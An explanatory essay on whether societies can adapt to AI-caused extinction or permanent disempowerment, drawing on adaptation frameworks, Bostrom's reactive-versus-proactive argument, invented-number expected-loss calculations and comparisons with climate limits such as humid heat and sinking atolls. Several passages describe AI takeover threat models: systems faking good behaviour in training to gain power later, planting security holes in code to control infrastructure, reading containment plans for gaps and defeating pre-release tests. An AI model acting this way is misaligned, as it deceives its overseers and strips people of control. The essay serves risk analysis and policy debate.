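# Why extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI would leave no room for adaptation

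## What is adaptation, and what does it require?

Governments can reduce the harm from a warming climate in two ways. Mitigation means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause the warming, and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that still occurs, with sea walls, hardier crops and cooler buildings. Researchers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed this distinction to ask how much of the danger from advanced AI a society must stop at its source, and how much it can absorb by changing itself. Most dangers call for some of both. But AI systems might cause everyone's death, or gain power over the world that people could never take back, and it is hard to see how people could adapt after either outcome. Whether adaptation is impossible in these cases depends on what it is and what it needs in order to work.

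The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines mitigation as human intervention to reduce the sources of greenhouse gases or enhance their sinks, such as forests. It defines adaptation as adjustment to actual or expected changes in climate that moderates harm or exploits opportunities. Mitigation reduces all the impacts of climate change, including beneficial ones, and so leaves less to adapt to. In the glossary of the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022), which also has an entry for the limits of adaptation, natural systems adjust to the actual climate, while human systems can also adjust to the climate that people expect.

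*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to AI systems that approach or exceed human abilities. It defines adaptation as adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm from AI, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". A measure therefore counts as adaptation if it lowers the expected harm without changing which AI systems exist or who has access to them. A law against using a model to rig an election is adaptation, but a rule against releasing the model is not, because it changes who has access. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that change which systems developers build or release "capability-modifying interventions", or, more plainly, prevention.

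Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why prevention will not be enough. First, training is getting cheaper, so regulators would have to watch ever smaller developers, and eventually perhaps private citizens. By the estimates they cite, the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards if they have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after researchers got access to them. Third, prevention also blocks beneficial uses. A model without information about virology is less useful to bioterrorists but also to medical students, much as climate mitigation prevents the welcome effects of warming along with the harmful ones. Bernardi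 and colleagues still support prevention and call adaptation a complement to it. In an appendix, they worry that readers will mistake the paper for a call to care less about what developers build.

### Where adaptation acts

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish five links in the chain from an AI system to the damage it does. First, someone develops a capability. The capability then diffuses, meaning that various users get access to it. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, either on purpose (misuse) or not (accident). That use leads to an initial harm, which is the first harmful event. The initial harm then leads to a wider impact, which one might measure in lives, lost income or damage to national security.

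Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to the recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (the use). One message succeeds, and the criminal gets into the company's files (the initial harm). He sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weak points, and people die as a result (the impact).

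Prevention acts on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on the remaining links, and each has its own kind of measure:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can keep the names and contact details of its staff out of reach, so that the criminal has nobody to write to. A credible threat of punishment belongs here too. The penalty comes after the crime, but it is the prospect of it that deters.
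- Defence takes the phishing attempt as given and lowers the chance that it succeeds. The company can train its staff to recognise such messages, install tools that flag them, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- Remedy takes the break-in as given and limits what follows. The company can place false and misleading documents on its servers among the real ones. Governments can make it less attractive for engineers to go and work for the foreign state, since documents are often of little use without the know-how of the people who wrote them.

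Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which an analyst can sort into the five links in several equally valid ways. They advise choosing the use, harm or impact of interest first and then placing the others around it. They add in a footnote that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", because an AI system that has escaped human control may have no user. Without a user, it is unclear whom the threat of punishment would deter, and avoidance has to rely on keeping resources out of the system's reach.

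### The cycle

Adaptation is a process that a society has to repeat, and Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle of three steps.

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks. This begins with a threat model, an account of the particular path by which an AI system might cause harm. The evidence can come early, from reports of large training runs or from tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It can also come late, from data on how people use the system or from reports of incidents.
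2. Find possible responses and choose among them. Sometimes the right response does not exist yet and someone has to invent it, as engineers invented the airbag. Each candidate then needs weighing for its cost, its effectiveness and its side effects on beneficial uses.
3. Implement the response and measure whether it works. The result feeds back into the first step, because some risk will remain.

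Societies tend to stall at the third step. People widely understood the harms of smoking decades before governments acted on them. Bernardi and colleagues write that adaptation requires a shared understanding of the problem, institutions with the money and skill to respond, and often coordination between countries. They expect the cycle to be harder to carry out for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI changes faster and often causes harm indirectly.

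A society can run the cycle before or after the harm. Reactive adaptation responds to harm that has already appeared. Advance adaptation responds to harm that people expect. Bernardi and colleagues call this proactive adaptation, and the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* calls it anticipatory. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities had spread.

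Remedy acts on a late link in the causal chain, but people may have to prepare it long before the damage occurs, so it isn't always reactive adaptation. The false documents limit the damage from a theft only if they were on the server when the thief arrived, and a backup generator doesn't help a hospital that orders it during the blackout. So when someone proposes to "adapt" to an AI disaster, it helps to ask which link the measure acts on and when somebody would have to put it in place.

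Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean how well a society can run the cycle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover resisting, absorbing and recovering from shocks as well as adapting to them. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between coping with a shock, which keeps a system as it was, and adapting, which may mean changing it. Whatever the definition, there is little demonstrated resilience to AI so far, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

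### Four conditions

The cycle cannot run on nothing. Bernardi and colleagues do not list its preconditions, but one can read four of them off its steps.

1. Living people. Someone has to notice the risk, choose the response and carry it out.
2. Information about the harm. Without it the first step has no content, and at the end of the third nobody can tell whether the response worked.
3. Power to act on that information. One remedy for a manipulated election is to hold it again, as authorities in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done with disputed votes. It presupposes an authority that can still call an election and make the result stick.
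4. Time. A society has to complete at least one turn of the cycle before the harm is beyond repair. Bernardi and colleagues see the difficulty themselves: some risks may be path-dependent, so that even a temporary failure to check them leads to permanent damage.

Reactive adaptation needs all four after the harm has appeared, while advance adaptation needs them beforehand and uses a forecast instead of information about actual harm.

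Adaptation depends more strictly on some of these conditions than on others. A society short of information or time can often get by with a late or clumsy response. Below some level of power, however, a society's response makes no difference, and if no one is alive, there can be no response at all.

### The outcomes that would remove them

Four terms for the worst outcomes recur in this field, and writers do not always keep them apart.

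Extinction is the simplest of these endpoints. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023), the philosopher who co-wrote the adaptation paper, argues that only premature extinction is a catastrophe, because humanity will die out at some point anyway, and that extinction need not be a loss if our descendants evolve into another species.

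An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain power over the world that humans cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as a loss of control to the AI systems themselves, and sketches one route in which systems whose goals conflict with human interests might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. "Loss of control" alone is a broader term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a system, and writers differ on whether people might regain control afterwards.

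Permanent disempowerment, which may follow a takeover, means that humans have lost for good the power to decide their collective future, though they may live on in large numbers and in comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki require both that people have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and that they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Heavy reliance on machines does not meet the second requirement as long as people can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment also does not require a sudden seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the slow replacement of people in the economy, culture and government could have the same result.

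Existential catastrophe is the widest of the four terms. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) to describe outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted these terminal outcomes with endurable ones, which people can recover from or find ways to cope with. He counted a decade under a Nazi-style empire as endurable, so endurable outcomes can involve great suffering. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are the usual examples of existential catastrophe, but Greaves also includes a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns.

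Set against the four conditions, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Living people | Information | Power to act | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | lost | lost with them | lost with them | lost with them |
| AI takeover | may remain | may remain | lost | too late to help |
| Permanent disempowerment | may remain | may remain | lost for good | too late to help |
| Existential catastrophe | lost only if it is extinction | may remain if people do | lost, or too small to undo the damage | too late to help |

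Permanently disempowered people might fully understand what had happened to them and have centuries to think about it, but they would have no way to carry out the third step of the cycle. Time and information matter earlier, while people still have power. A fast takeover could be over before anyone had completed the cycle once, and a well-hidden one might never trigger the first step.

Calling an outcome an "existential catastrophe" is partly a value judgement, and the table does not depend on that judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe but accepts that this is open to question. Greaves holds that rule by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. But people who could never take power back would have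 lost the means to adapt, even if their rulers were kind.

The table depends on the word "permanent". If people later regained power, they were never permanently disempowered, so it is true by definition that permanently disempowered people cannot regain power. But nobody could be certain at the time whether a real event fit that definition. Greaves imagines an observer just after a totalitarian regime has used AI to take over the world. The regime looks as if it will last forever, but the observer cannot rule out that it will be short-lived.

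## Why would extinction or permanent disempowerment rule adaptation out?

The argument that adaptation cannot answer the worst outcomes of AI sets the four conditions for adaptation against what those outcomes leave behind.

1. People can adapt to a harm after it has appeared only if some of them are alive, know about the harm, and have the power and the time to do something about it.
2. Extinction leaves nobody alive.
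3. Permanent disempowerment leaves people who have lost, for good, the power to decide their collective future.
4. So nobody can adapt to either outcome after it has happened.

The argument is hard to attack because premises 2 and 3 only repeat definitions, but it fits disempowerment slightly less well than extinction. People under the permanent rule of AI systems might still make their lives more bearable, and on a generous reading of the IPCC's definition that would count as adaptation, since it moderates harm. Bostrom gives a life sentence in prison as an example of a terminal outcome for a single person. A prisoner can improve his life by finding friends, a routine and a job in the library, but he remains in prison. Similarly, disempowered people could cope as individuals, within the limits their rulers allowed, but they could not choose a different arrangement as a society and put it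 into effect.

### From trial and error to foresight

Bostrom made this argument in a 2002 paper, before the current worry about AI. He observed that people have learned to manage dangers by meeting them many times. His examples include dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, the Chernobyl disaster, two world wars and AIDS. These killed many people, but survivors could always see what had gone wrong and do better. Bostrom calls the resulting habit the reactive approach: "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". He calls it "unworkable" for existential risks, because nobody gets a chance to learn from the error.

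Bostrom objects to waiting until after a disaster to respond. After an ordinary disaster, people may ban the technology that caused it, which is prevention, or learn to live with it, which is adaptation. After a terminal disaster, it is too late for either. He instead proposes a proactive approach, in which people foresee a threat and pay for countermeasures before it arrives. Those countermeasures can also be preventive or adaptive, so his objection applies to reactive prevention as much as to reactive adaptation, and it doesn't apply to adaptation in advance.

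In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that people must get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", and acknowledged that this is difficult. Few institutions can act so rationally on a hypothetical danger. Clumsy attempts might increase the total risk, for example if leaders use speculative threats to justify aggression, expensive security agencies or curbs on civil liberties.

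In his 2002 paper, Bostrom supposes that a laboratory has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom, and that such machines make it much easier to build self-replicating robots that would destroy the biosphere than to build a defence against them. He argues that responsible states would have to stop the machines from spreading, if necessary by attacking a country that refused to cooperate. They could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because it "might itself be the end". Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, replies that people acting in the name of the greater good have often destroyed life on a massive scale, and that such an attack could as easily help to cause an existential catastrophe as avert one. Burton's objection shows that acting early has its own risks, though it doesn't refute the argument against waiting.

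In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also contrasts foresight with trial and error and writes that existential risks "allow no second chances". Humanity would need institutions that prevent even one such catastrophe over its entire future, a more demanding standard than getting things right the first time. In an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he said that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, and that this works only while people "can still feel the sting". He did not consider Covid-19 a plausible existential threat.

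Burton, of Goldsmiths, University of London, restates Bostrom's claim in evolutionary terms, saying that existential risk offers no opportunity for adaptive change. To explain why, he borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's distinction between levels of learning. First-order learning is trial and error on a single problem, as when a child touches a hot stove and learns to leave it alone. Because errors can do harm, people and other organisms also learn how to learn, which Bateson called deutero-learning. They form habits that work for a class of problems. After a few more accidents, for example, the child starts to test anything near a flame before picking it up.

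Existential risk blocks both kinds of learning. Nobody survives the first error to learn from it, so a habit that grows out of many such errors can never form. Burton concludes that people face a problem of third-order learning, in which they have to acquire the benefits of the habit without ever having made the mistakes. He expects their foresight about AI to rely on abilities such as abstract reasoning, which humanity acquired over millennia through trial and error with other problems.

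*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) describes one way people could lose the power to adapt to AI. AI assistants were already writing a substantial share of the world's computer code when the paper appeared. Future systems could plant security holes in that code and later use them to control the computers behind banking, communication, supply chains, armed forces and governments. People might then lose control irreversibly, "rendering human intervention ineffective". They could be alive and well informed, but their orders would have to pass through computers they no longer controlled.

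Krueger (2026) argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". David Krueger is a professor at the Mila laboratory in Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He was answering a January 2026 survey about what capacities people should cultivate to be resilient in the age of AI, and he objected that its questions took the continued existence of humans for granted. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes its course, and he thinks extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not.

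Taken literally, that sentence is too strong. If a bank's new fraud controls protect a pensioner's savings, she benefits, even if everyone dies ten years later. The sentence is more plausible as a claim about the period after extinction, when earlier resilience work can't help anyone, and about priorities before it. Krueger mainly wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. He grants that other measures may reduce the risk of extinction, but does not think they can reduce it to an acceptable level.

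### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The numbered argument establishes only the weak conclusion that nobody can adapt after extinction or permanent disempowerment. A much stronger conclusion is that adaptation cannot help reduce the risk of these outcomes. Someone who believed this would tell governments to put all their effort into controlling which AI systems exist, and to expect no help against a takeover from better computer security, emergency planning or public institutions.

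The step from the weak conclusion to the strong one requires at least three more premises:

- No advance adaptation makes extinction or permanent disempowerment less likely.
- The catastrophe comes in a single step, without an earlier, endurable stage at which people could still stop it.
- People who deal with lesser harms are no better prepared for the terminal one.

Bostrom himself rejects the premise about advance adaptation. He wrote in 2002 that measures which help against ordinary epidemics, such as disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of quarantine, would also reduce the existential risk from pandemics. These are forms of adaptation, since none of them changes which viruses exist. Even in his example of atomic assemblers, he would ban their spread only until reliable defences are in place, so prevention gives people time to adapt in advance.

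Unlike a virus, an AI system capable of taking over the world might well read the plans for containing it and look for gaps. This is a reason to expect advance measures to be harder to design and less reliable against AI than against epidemics. Showing that they are useless would require examining particular measures against particular systems.

The premise that the catastrophe comes in a single step conflicts with the usual way of analysing extinction risks. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it grows to a global scale. Resilience, in their narrower sense of the word, lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. Extinction happens only if all three layers fail,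 so its probability is the product of three numbers:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it is global)

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that spending substantially on every layer is usually best. They add that advance work can strengthen the response layer.

The formula also holds for AI, but its probabilities might be unusual. An AI system clever enough to get past the tests before its release may also be clever enough to defeat the response, so the second probability would be close to one and might be very hard to lower. The strong conclusion would then be roughly true for that system, but not for a less capable one if people could notice and stop its first attempt to gain power. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also restrict their analysis to extinction, so it applies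 to permanent disempowerment only by analogy.

Burton objects to the same premise for a different reason. He rejects the sharp line Bostrom draws between endurable and terminal catastrophes because an endurable one can grow into a terminal one. Bostrom counts the thinning of the ozone layer as endurable, but Burton replies that people can say so only in hindsight. If nobody had noticed the ozone hole in the 1980s, or if the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, had failed, the damage might have become existential. By dealing with the smaller disaster, governments reduced the risk of the larger one. Burton suspects that many existential catastrophes would have such precursors. Terrorists who released a doomsday weapon, for example, might be reacting to wars, poverty or injustice that others could have addressed earlier.

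The ozone case is good evidence against the single-step premise, but weaker evidence for adaptation. The Montreal Protocol cut production of the chemicals that caused the damage, which stopped it at its source. In the terms used for AI, that is prevention, even though it came after harm had appeared. Adaptation would have meant measures such as sun cream and hats, which would not have closed the hole. Similarly, the main benefit of an endurable AI disaster might be that it leads governments to restrict the systems that caused it. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom allows that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might boost efforts to reduce existential risk, though he calls this the worst possible way to concentrate people's minds.

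The remaining premise is that people can learn nothing from lesser harms. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, argues that a civilisation which copes well with threats like pandemics and nuclear war will be better placed to face an extinction-level threat, with more resources, a greater ability to coordinate, and better tools for spotting new dangers. This is plausible for general capacities, but less so for lessons about specific risks. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a species-destroying one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Researchers disagree about whether failures of weaker AI systems could be similarly informative about an AI catastrophe.

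So there is reason to doubt all three premises, and the writers who popularized the weak conclusion do not assert the strong one. Someone might give up the strong conclusion and still argue that adaptation helps too little to deserve much attention. A small calculation makes it easier to see what determines how much adaptation helps.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that an AI incident does one of two things. It usually causes endurable damage, which counts as 1 unit. With probability *s* it causes terminal damage instead, which counts as 100 units. Suppose also that adaptation removes a share *a* of the endurable damage, and none of the terminal damage, in line with the weak conclusion. The expected loss from an incident, meaning the average over both possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is then

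(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) + 100*s*

If *s* is 5% and there is no adaptation (*a* = 0), the expected loss is 0.95 + 5 = 5.95. The terminal outcome happens in one incident out of twenty but accounts for 84% of that loss.

Very successful adaptation to endurable damage (*a* = 90%) reduces the expected loss to 0.095 + 5 = 5.095, a cut of 14%. Even perfect adaptation would cut it by no more than 16%, because adaptation cannot reduce the remaining 5 units. If advance measures instead halve *s*, to 2.5%, the expected loss is 0.975 + 2.5 = 3.475, a cut of 42%. If prevention halves the chance that any incident occurs, the expected loss also halves, because both kinds of incident become half as likely.

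Two of these measures count as adaptation, but they do very different amounts of good. Cleaning up after endurable incidents barely reduces the larger part of the loss. Keeping an endurable incident from becoming terminal does almost as much good as prevention, and it can fully count as advance adaptation, because it need not change which AI systems exist. An example might be a power grid that people can run by hand if an AI system has taken over its computers. Together, the three measures would cut the expected loss by 78%, to about 1.3.

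These percentages depend heavily on setting terminal damage at 100. The table below gives the cut in expected loss for three values of terminal damage, with *s* at 5% as before.

| Measure | Terminal damage 10 | Terminal damage 100 | Terminal damage 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation removes 90% of endurable damage | 59% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Advance measures halve *s* | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Prevention halves the chance of an incident | 50% | 50% | 50% |

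With these numbers, halving *s* does more good than removing 90% of the endurable damage only if the terminal outcome is more than about 35 times as bad as the endurable one. Whether it is depends partly on ethics. Bostrom's 2013 paper makes the case for a very large ratio. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ lives. Assuming future lives count as much as present ones, Bostrom infers that reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. On that view, the right-hand column of the table is much too conservative.

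Other people would choose a far smaller number. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of what the public thinks about extinction, describes the view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now alive, which would make it not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Bostrom argues that many ethical theories support efforts to reduce existential risk, but he accepts that they may differ substantially on how much priority it deserves. He cites the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Permanent disempowerment is even harder to put a number on, because if people went on living in comfort, opinions of the loss would range from enormous to hardly any.

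The example assumes that both kinds of damage can be measured in the same finite units, which one might dispute. If extinction is infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite for every *s* above zero, and the formula cannot distinguish a 5% risk from a 2.5% risk. Without the assumption, one can still say that a smaller *s* is better, but not how much endurable damage would be worth accepting to get it.

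The calculation also leaves out what each measure costs, and it treats *a* and *s* as independent, which they may not be. A hospital that can work without its computers suffers less in an ordinary cyberattack and depends less on machines that a hostile AI system might control, so the same preparation would raise *a* and lower *s*. But raising *a* could also keep *s* from falling. If people need to feel the harm of a disaster to learn from it, as Ord suggests, a society that absorbs 90% of the damage may see little reason to change.

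This matters because there could be many incidents. If *s* stays at 5%, the chance of getting through fourteen incidents without a terminal one is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, however well people adapt to the endurable ones. If advance measures have halved *s*, the chance falls to about 49% after twenty-eight incidents instead. Halving *s* once only postpones the problem, which is why Ord's requirement that humanity never fail even once is so demanding.

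The total risk is lower if people learn from each incident. Suppose every endurable incident leads to improvements that lower *s* by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, then to 3.2%, and so on. The chance that a terminal incident ever happens is then only about 22%, even if the incidents never stop. Nobody knows whether people would learn that much from AI incidents. Even if they did, the first incident would still carry the full 5% risk, and only measures taken before it could lower that risk.

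### Compensation, insurance and liability

Some of the usual remedies for harm assume that people will survive it. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes as a remedy for cyberattacks because these schemes spread the costs, and note that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. After permanent disempowerment, many people would have claims, but no court could enforce them against the AI systems in power.

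Legal liability would also fail to deter a company from risking extinction. Liability works mainly by making companies fear being sued for the harm they cause, and a company has no reason to fear a lawsuit that nobody will be alive to bring. Insurance against extinction would fail too, because nobody could collect on the policy. Bostrom makes a similar point about betting when he remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since he could not collect even if he won.

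In the example, if courts made a developer pay for all endurable damage, it would expect to pay 0.95 units per incident, or 16% of the full expected loss of 5.95. An insurer would base its premium on that part alone. Strict liability could then make companies careful about fraud, accidents and data theft without giving them any extra reason to worry about a takeover.

Governments can partly avoid this problem by penalising the creation of a risk, without waiting for the harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest making it more blameworthy to create or hide a potential catastrophic risk. For example, a regulator can fine a company for an unsafe test before a catastrophe leaves no regulator to collect the fine. But they warn that fear of blame also leads people to conceal what they have done, which can make the risk worse, so such penalties deter only if inspectors have a good chance of finding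 out.

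## Does climate change also set limits to adaptation?

Climate researchers also recognise harms that people cannot adapt to, yet they have not given up on adaptation. If adaptation always has limits, AI may be only one more example, and the weak conclusion, that nobody can adapt after extinction or permanent disempowerment, may matter less than it seems. Whether that is right depends on who is left to help when people can no longer adapt to climate change.

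The IPCC writes that adaptation has hard and soft limits. In GreenFacts' summary of the IPCC's definitions, no adaptive action can avoid an intolerable risk at a hard limit, while at a soft limit, options may exist but are not currently available. A farmer who cannot afford drought-resistant seed has reached a soft limit, which a loan might help him overcome. If no crop will grow on his land however much anyone spends, the limit is hard. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022), which covers the meeting where governments approved the IPCC's findings, many natural systems are already near their hard limits, and more will reach them as the world warms.

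### Humid heat and low islands

Sweat cools the skin by evaporating, and it evaporates slowly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure dangerous heat by the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth with air moving past it. It equals the air temperature at 100% humidity and is lower in drier air, so a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C could mean an air temperature of 35 °C at 100% humidity or about 46 °C at 50% humidity.

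Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that people could not adapt to long periods above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Human skin is at roughly 35 °C, so at higher wet-bulb temperatures the body cannot get rid of the heat it produces, even in the shade with a fan and plenty of water. They wrote that wet-bulb temperatures at the time never exceeded 31 °C anywhere, which seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

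The margin between the heat people can tolerate and the heat they face has shrunk, because the limit is lower than assumed and the heat has got worse. *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to test the threshold on people. The volunteers' bodies stopped coping at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35 °C. Penn State, where the researchers work, gives critical wet-bulb temperatures of 30–31 °C in warm, humid conditions and only 25–28 °C in hot, dry ones. The researchers doubt that any single cutoff holds everywhere, and they expect the limit to be lower still for older people. Scientific American reports a wet-bulb temperature of 33.6 °C in Jacobabad, Pakistan, and a higher one in Delhi.

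The measured limit is the point at which the body can no longer hold its temperature steady and starts to heat up, which becomes dangerous over hours. Crossing it doesn't kill everyone, since people still live in both cities. The volunteers were also not used to the heat, as *Why not 35 C*, a later article on the same experiments, points out. Air conditioning avoids the limit altogether, so extreme humid heat is a soft limit for an office worker in a rich city, dependent on money and a working power grid, but much closer to a hard limit for someone who has to harvest rice by hand.

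Atolls are a clearer case. An atoll is a ring of low coral islands, most of them no more than a few metres above the sea. The islanders drink rainwater and fresh groundwater, which floats in a thin layer on salt water. As the sea rises, waves wash over the land more often and salt gets into the groundwater. For a while people can build sea walls, raise their houses and buy desalination plants, and if they can't afford these, the limit is soft. But at some point the floods come too often for anyone to live there, and the islanders can adapt only by leaving.

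When an atoll becomes uninhabitable, its people can go somewhere else. For example, a treaty between Australia and Tuvalu lets a few hundred Tuvaluans settle in Australia each year. Other countries can also pay for the move, and people on other low coasts can see what happened and prepare. The world as a whole still has the four conditions for adaptation, which are living people, information, power and time, and so do most of the islanders. Humanity can endure the loss of an island, though the islanders' own loss may be permanent because they cannot take their land, graves and way of life with them.

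If AI systems held power over the whole world, no outside country would remain to take in refugees, compensate them or change its own policies in response. The hard limits of climate change usually cover only part of the world, so people elsewhere can still help, though they may not. A rich country can close its borders to islanders and leave people to suffer whom it could have helped, but it could also reverse that decision later.

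### When the limit covers most of the world

Climate change could also make so many regions too hot to survive in that too few people would be left elsewhere to help. Sherwood and Huber calculated that some regions would start to exceed a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C at about 7 °C of global warming. At 11–12 °C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. They thought burning fossil fuels could eventually cause 12 °C of warming. Since the measured limits of human heat tolerance are lower than the 35 °C they used, people might be in danger at less warming than they calculated.

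If most people had to move, the minority in cooler places would have to feed and house them while their own farms and ports were failing. Air conditioning would protect people indoors, but not livestock or outdoor workers.

The chance of such warming depends on how fast the probability falls as the temperature rises. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves give a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C, but they differ in the tail, which covers extreme values. The normal distribution has a thin tail, where the probability falls very fast, while the Pareto distribution has a fat tail, where it falls much more slowly. The table shows the chance of at least 10 °C of eventual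 warming under each curve, for three concentrations of greenhouse gases in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

| Concentration | Median warming | Chance of 10 °C or more, thin tail | Chance of 10 °C or more, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 2.5 °C | 1 in 10 billion | 0.83% |
| 700 ppm | 4.0 °C | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 900 ppm | 5.1 °C | 2.1% | 6.6% |

For a warming of at least 5 °C, the curves roughly agree at 700 ppm (29% and 25%), so evidence about ordinary outcomes can't show which curve has the right tail. Weitzman calls the exercise "little more than conjectural speculation". He relied on the IPCC's 2007 report, which gave 2–4.5 °C as the likely range for climate sensitivity. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed that range to 2.5–4 °C, which makes the larger figures in the table look too high. They still show how much the estimated probability of extreme warming can depend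 on the choice of curve, which the data hardly constrain.

Economic models may understate the harm from extreme warming. Weitzman shows that the damage formula in a well-known model puts the loss from 10 °C of warming at 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave output at 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year. Such a small loss is hard to believe in a world where most people's homes would be near or past the limits of human heat tolerance. Weitzman adds that the formula was meant only for small temperature changes.

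So the contrast with AI is weaker for extreme warming than for an atoll. Some people would probably survive and know what had gone wrong, but they might be too few and too poor to rebuild what they had lost, and they could not quickly cool the planet. That could be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. But the survivors would still govern themselves, unlike people permanently ruled by AI systems.

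### Whether people could change course in time

Extreme warming would take a long time to arrive, and people might stop it before then. Weitzman and the Yale economist William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to count on that. Their dispute began with what Weitzman called the Dismal Theorem, which he presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that people who are unsure how the climate works should use a probability distribution with a fatter catastrophic tail than their best model suggests. If the tail is fat enough and people dislike risk enough, the expected loss has no finite value, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

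*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simplified version of the theorem. As the amount people can consume, *c*, falls towards zero, the value of an extra unit rises in proportion to *c*^−α, where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. The probability of such a low *c* shrinks in proportion to *c*^*k*, where a small *k* means a fat tail. The expected value of an extra unit becomes infinite if its value rises fast enough relative to the fall in probability, which happens when α is greater than 1 + *k*. To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at how often national economies had collapsed, mainly in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a *k* of about 3, so α would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than the dislike of risk people actually show. He concludes that the theorem probably doesn't apply to climate change, though he still thinks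 extreme risks deserve careful attention.

But all the collapses in his data were national. When Liberia's economy collapsed, in one of the worst cases, other countries could still trade with Liberians, send them aid and take in those who fled. If the whole world economy collapsed, there would be no outside help, so the historical record may understate the probability of extreme losses.

The argument about changing course doesn't depend on the theorem. Reason magazine's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports that Nordhaus, in an earlier critique, argued that people would notice rapid warming and respond by cutting emissions, switching to cleaner technology or even engineering the climate. He contrasted this with the fear that a physics experiment might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could turn the whole Earth into strange matter. Someone who discovered the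 mistake a microsecond beforehand could do nothing about it.

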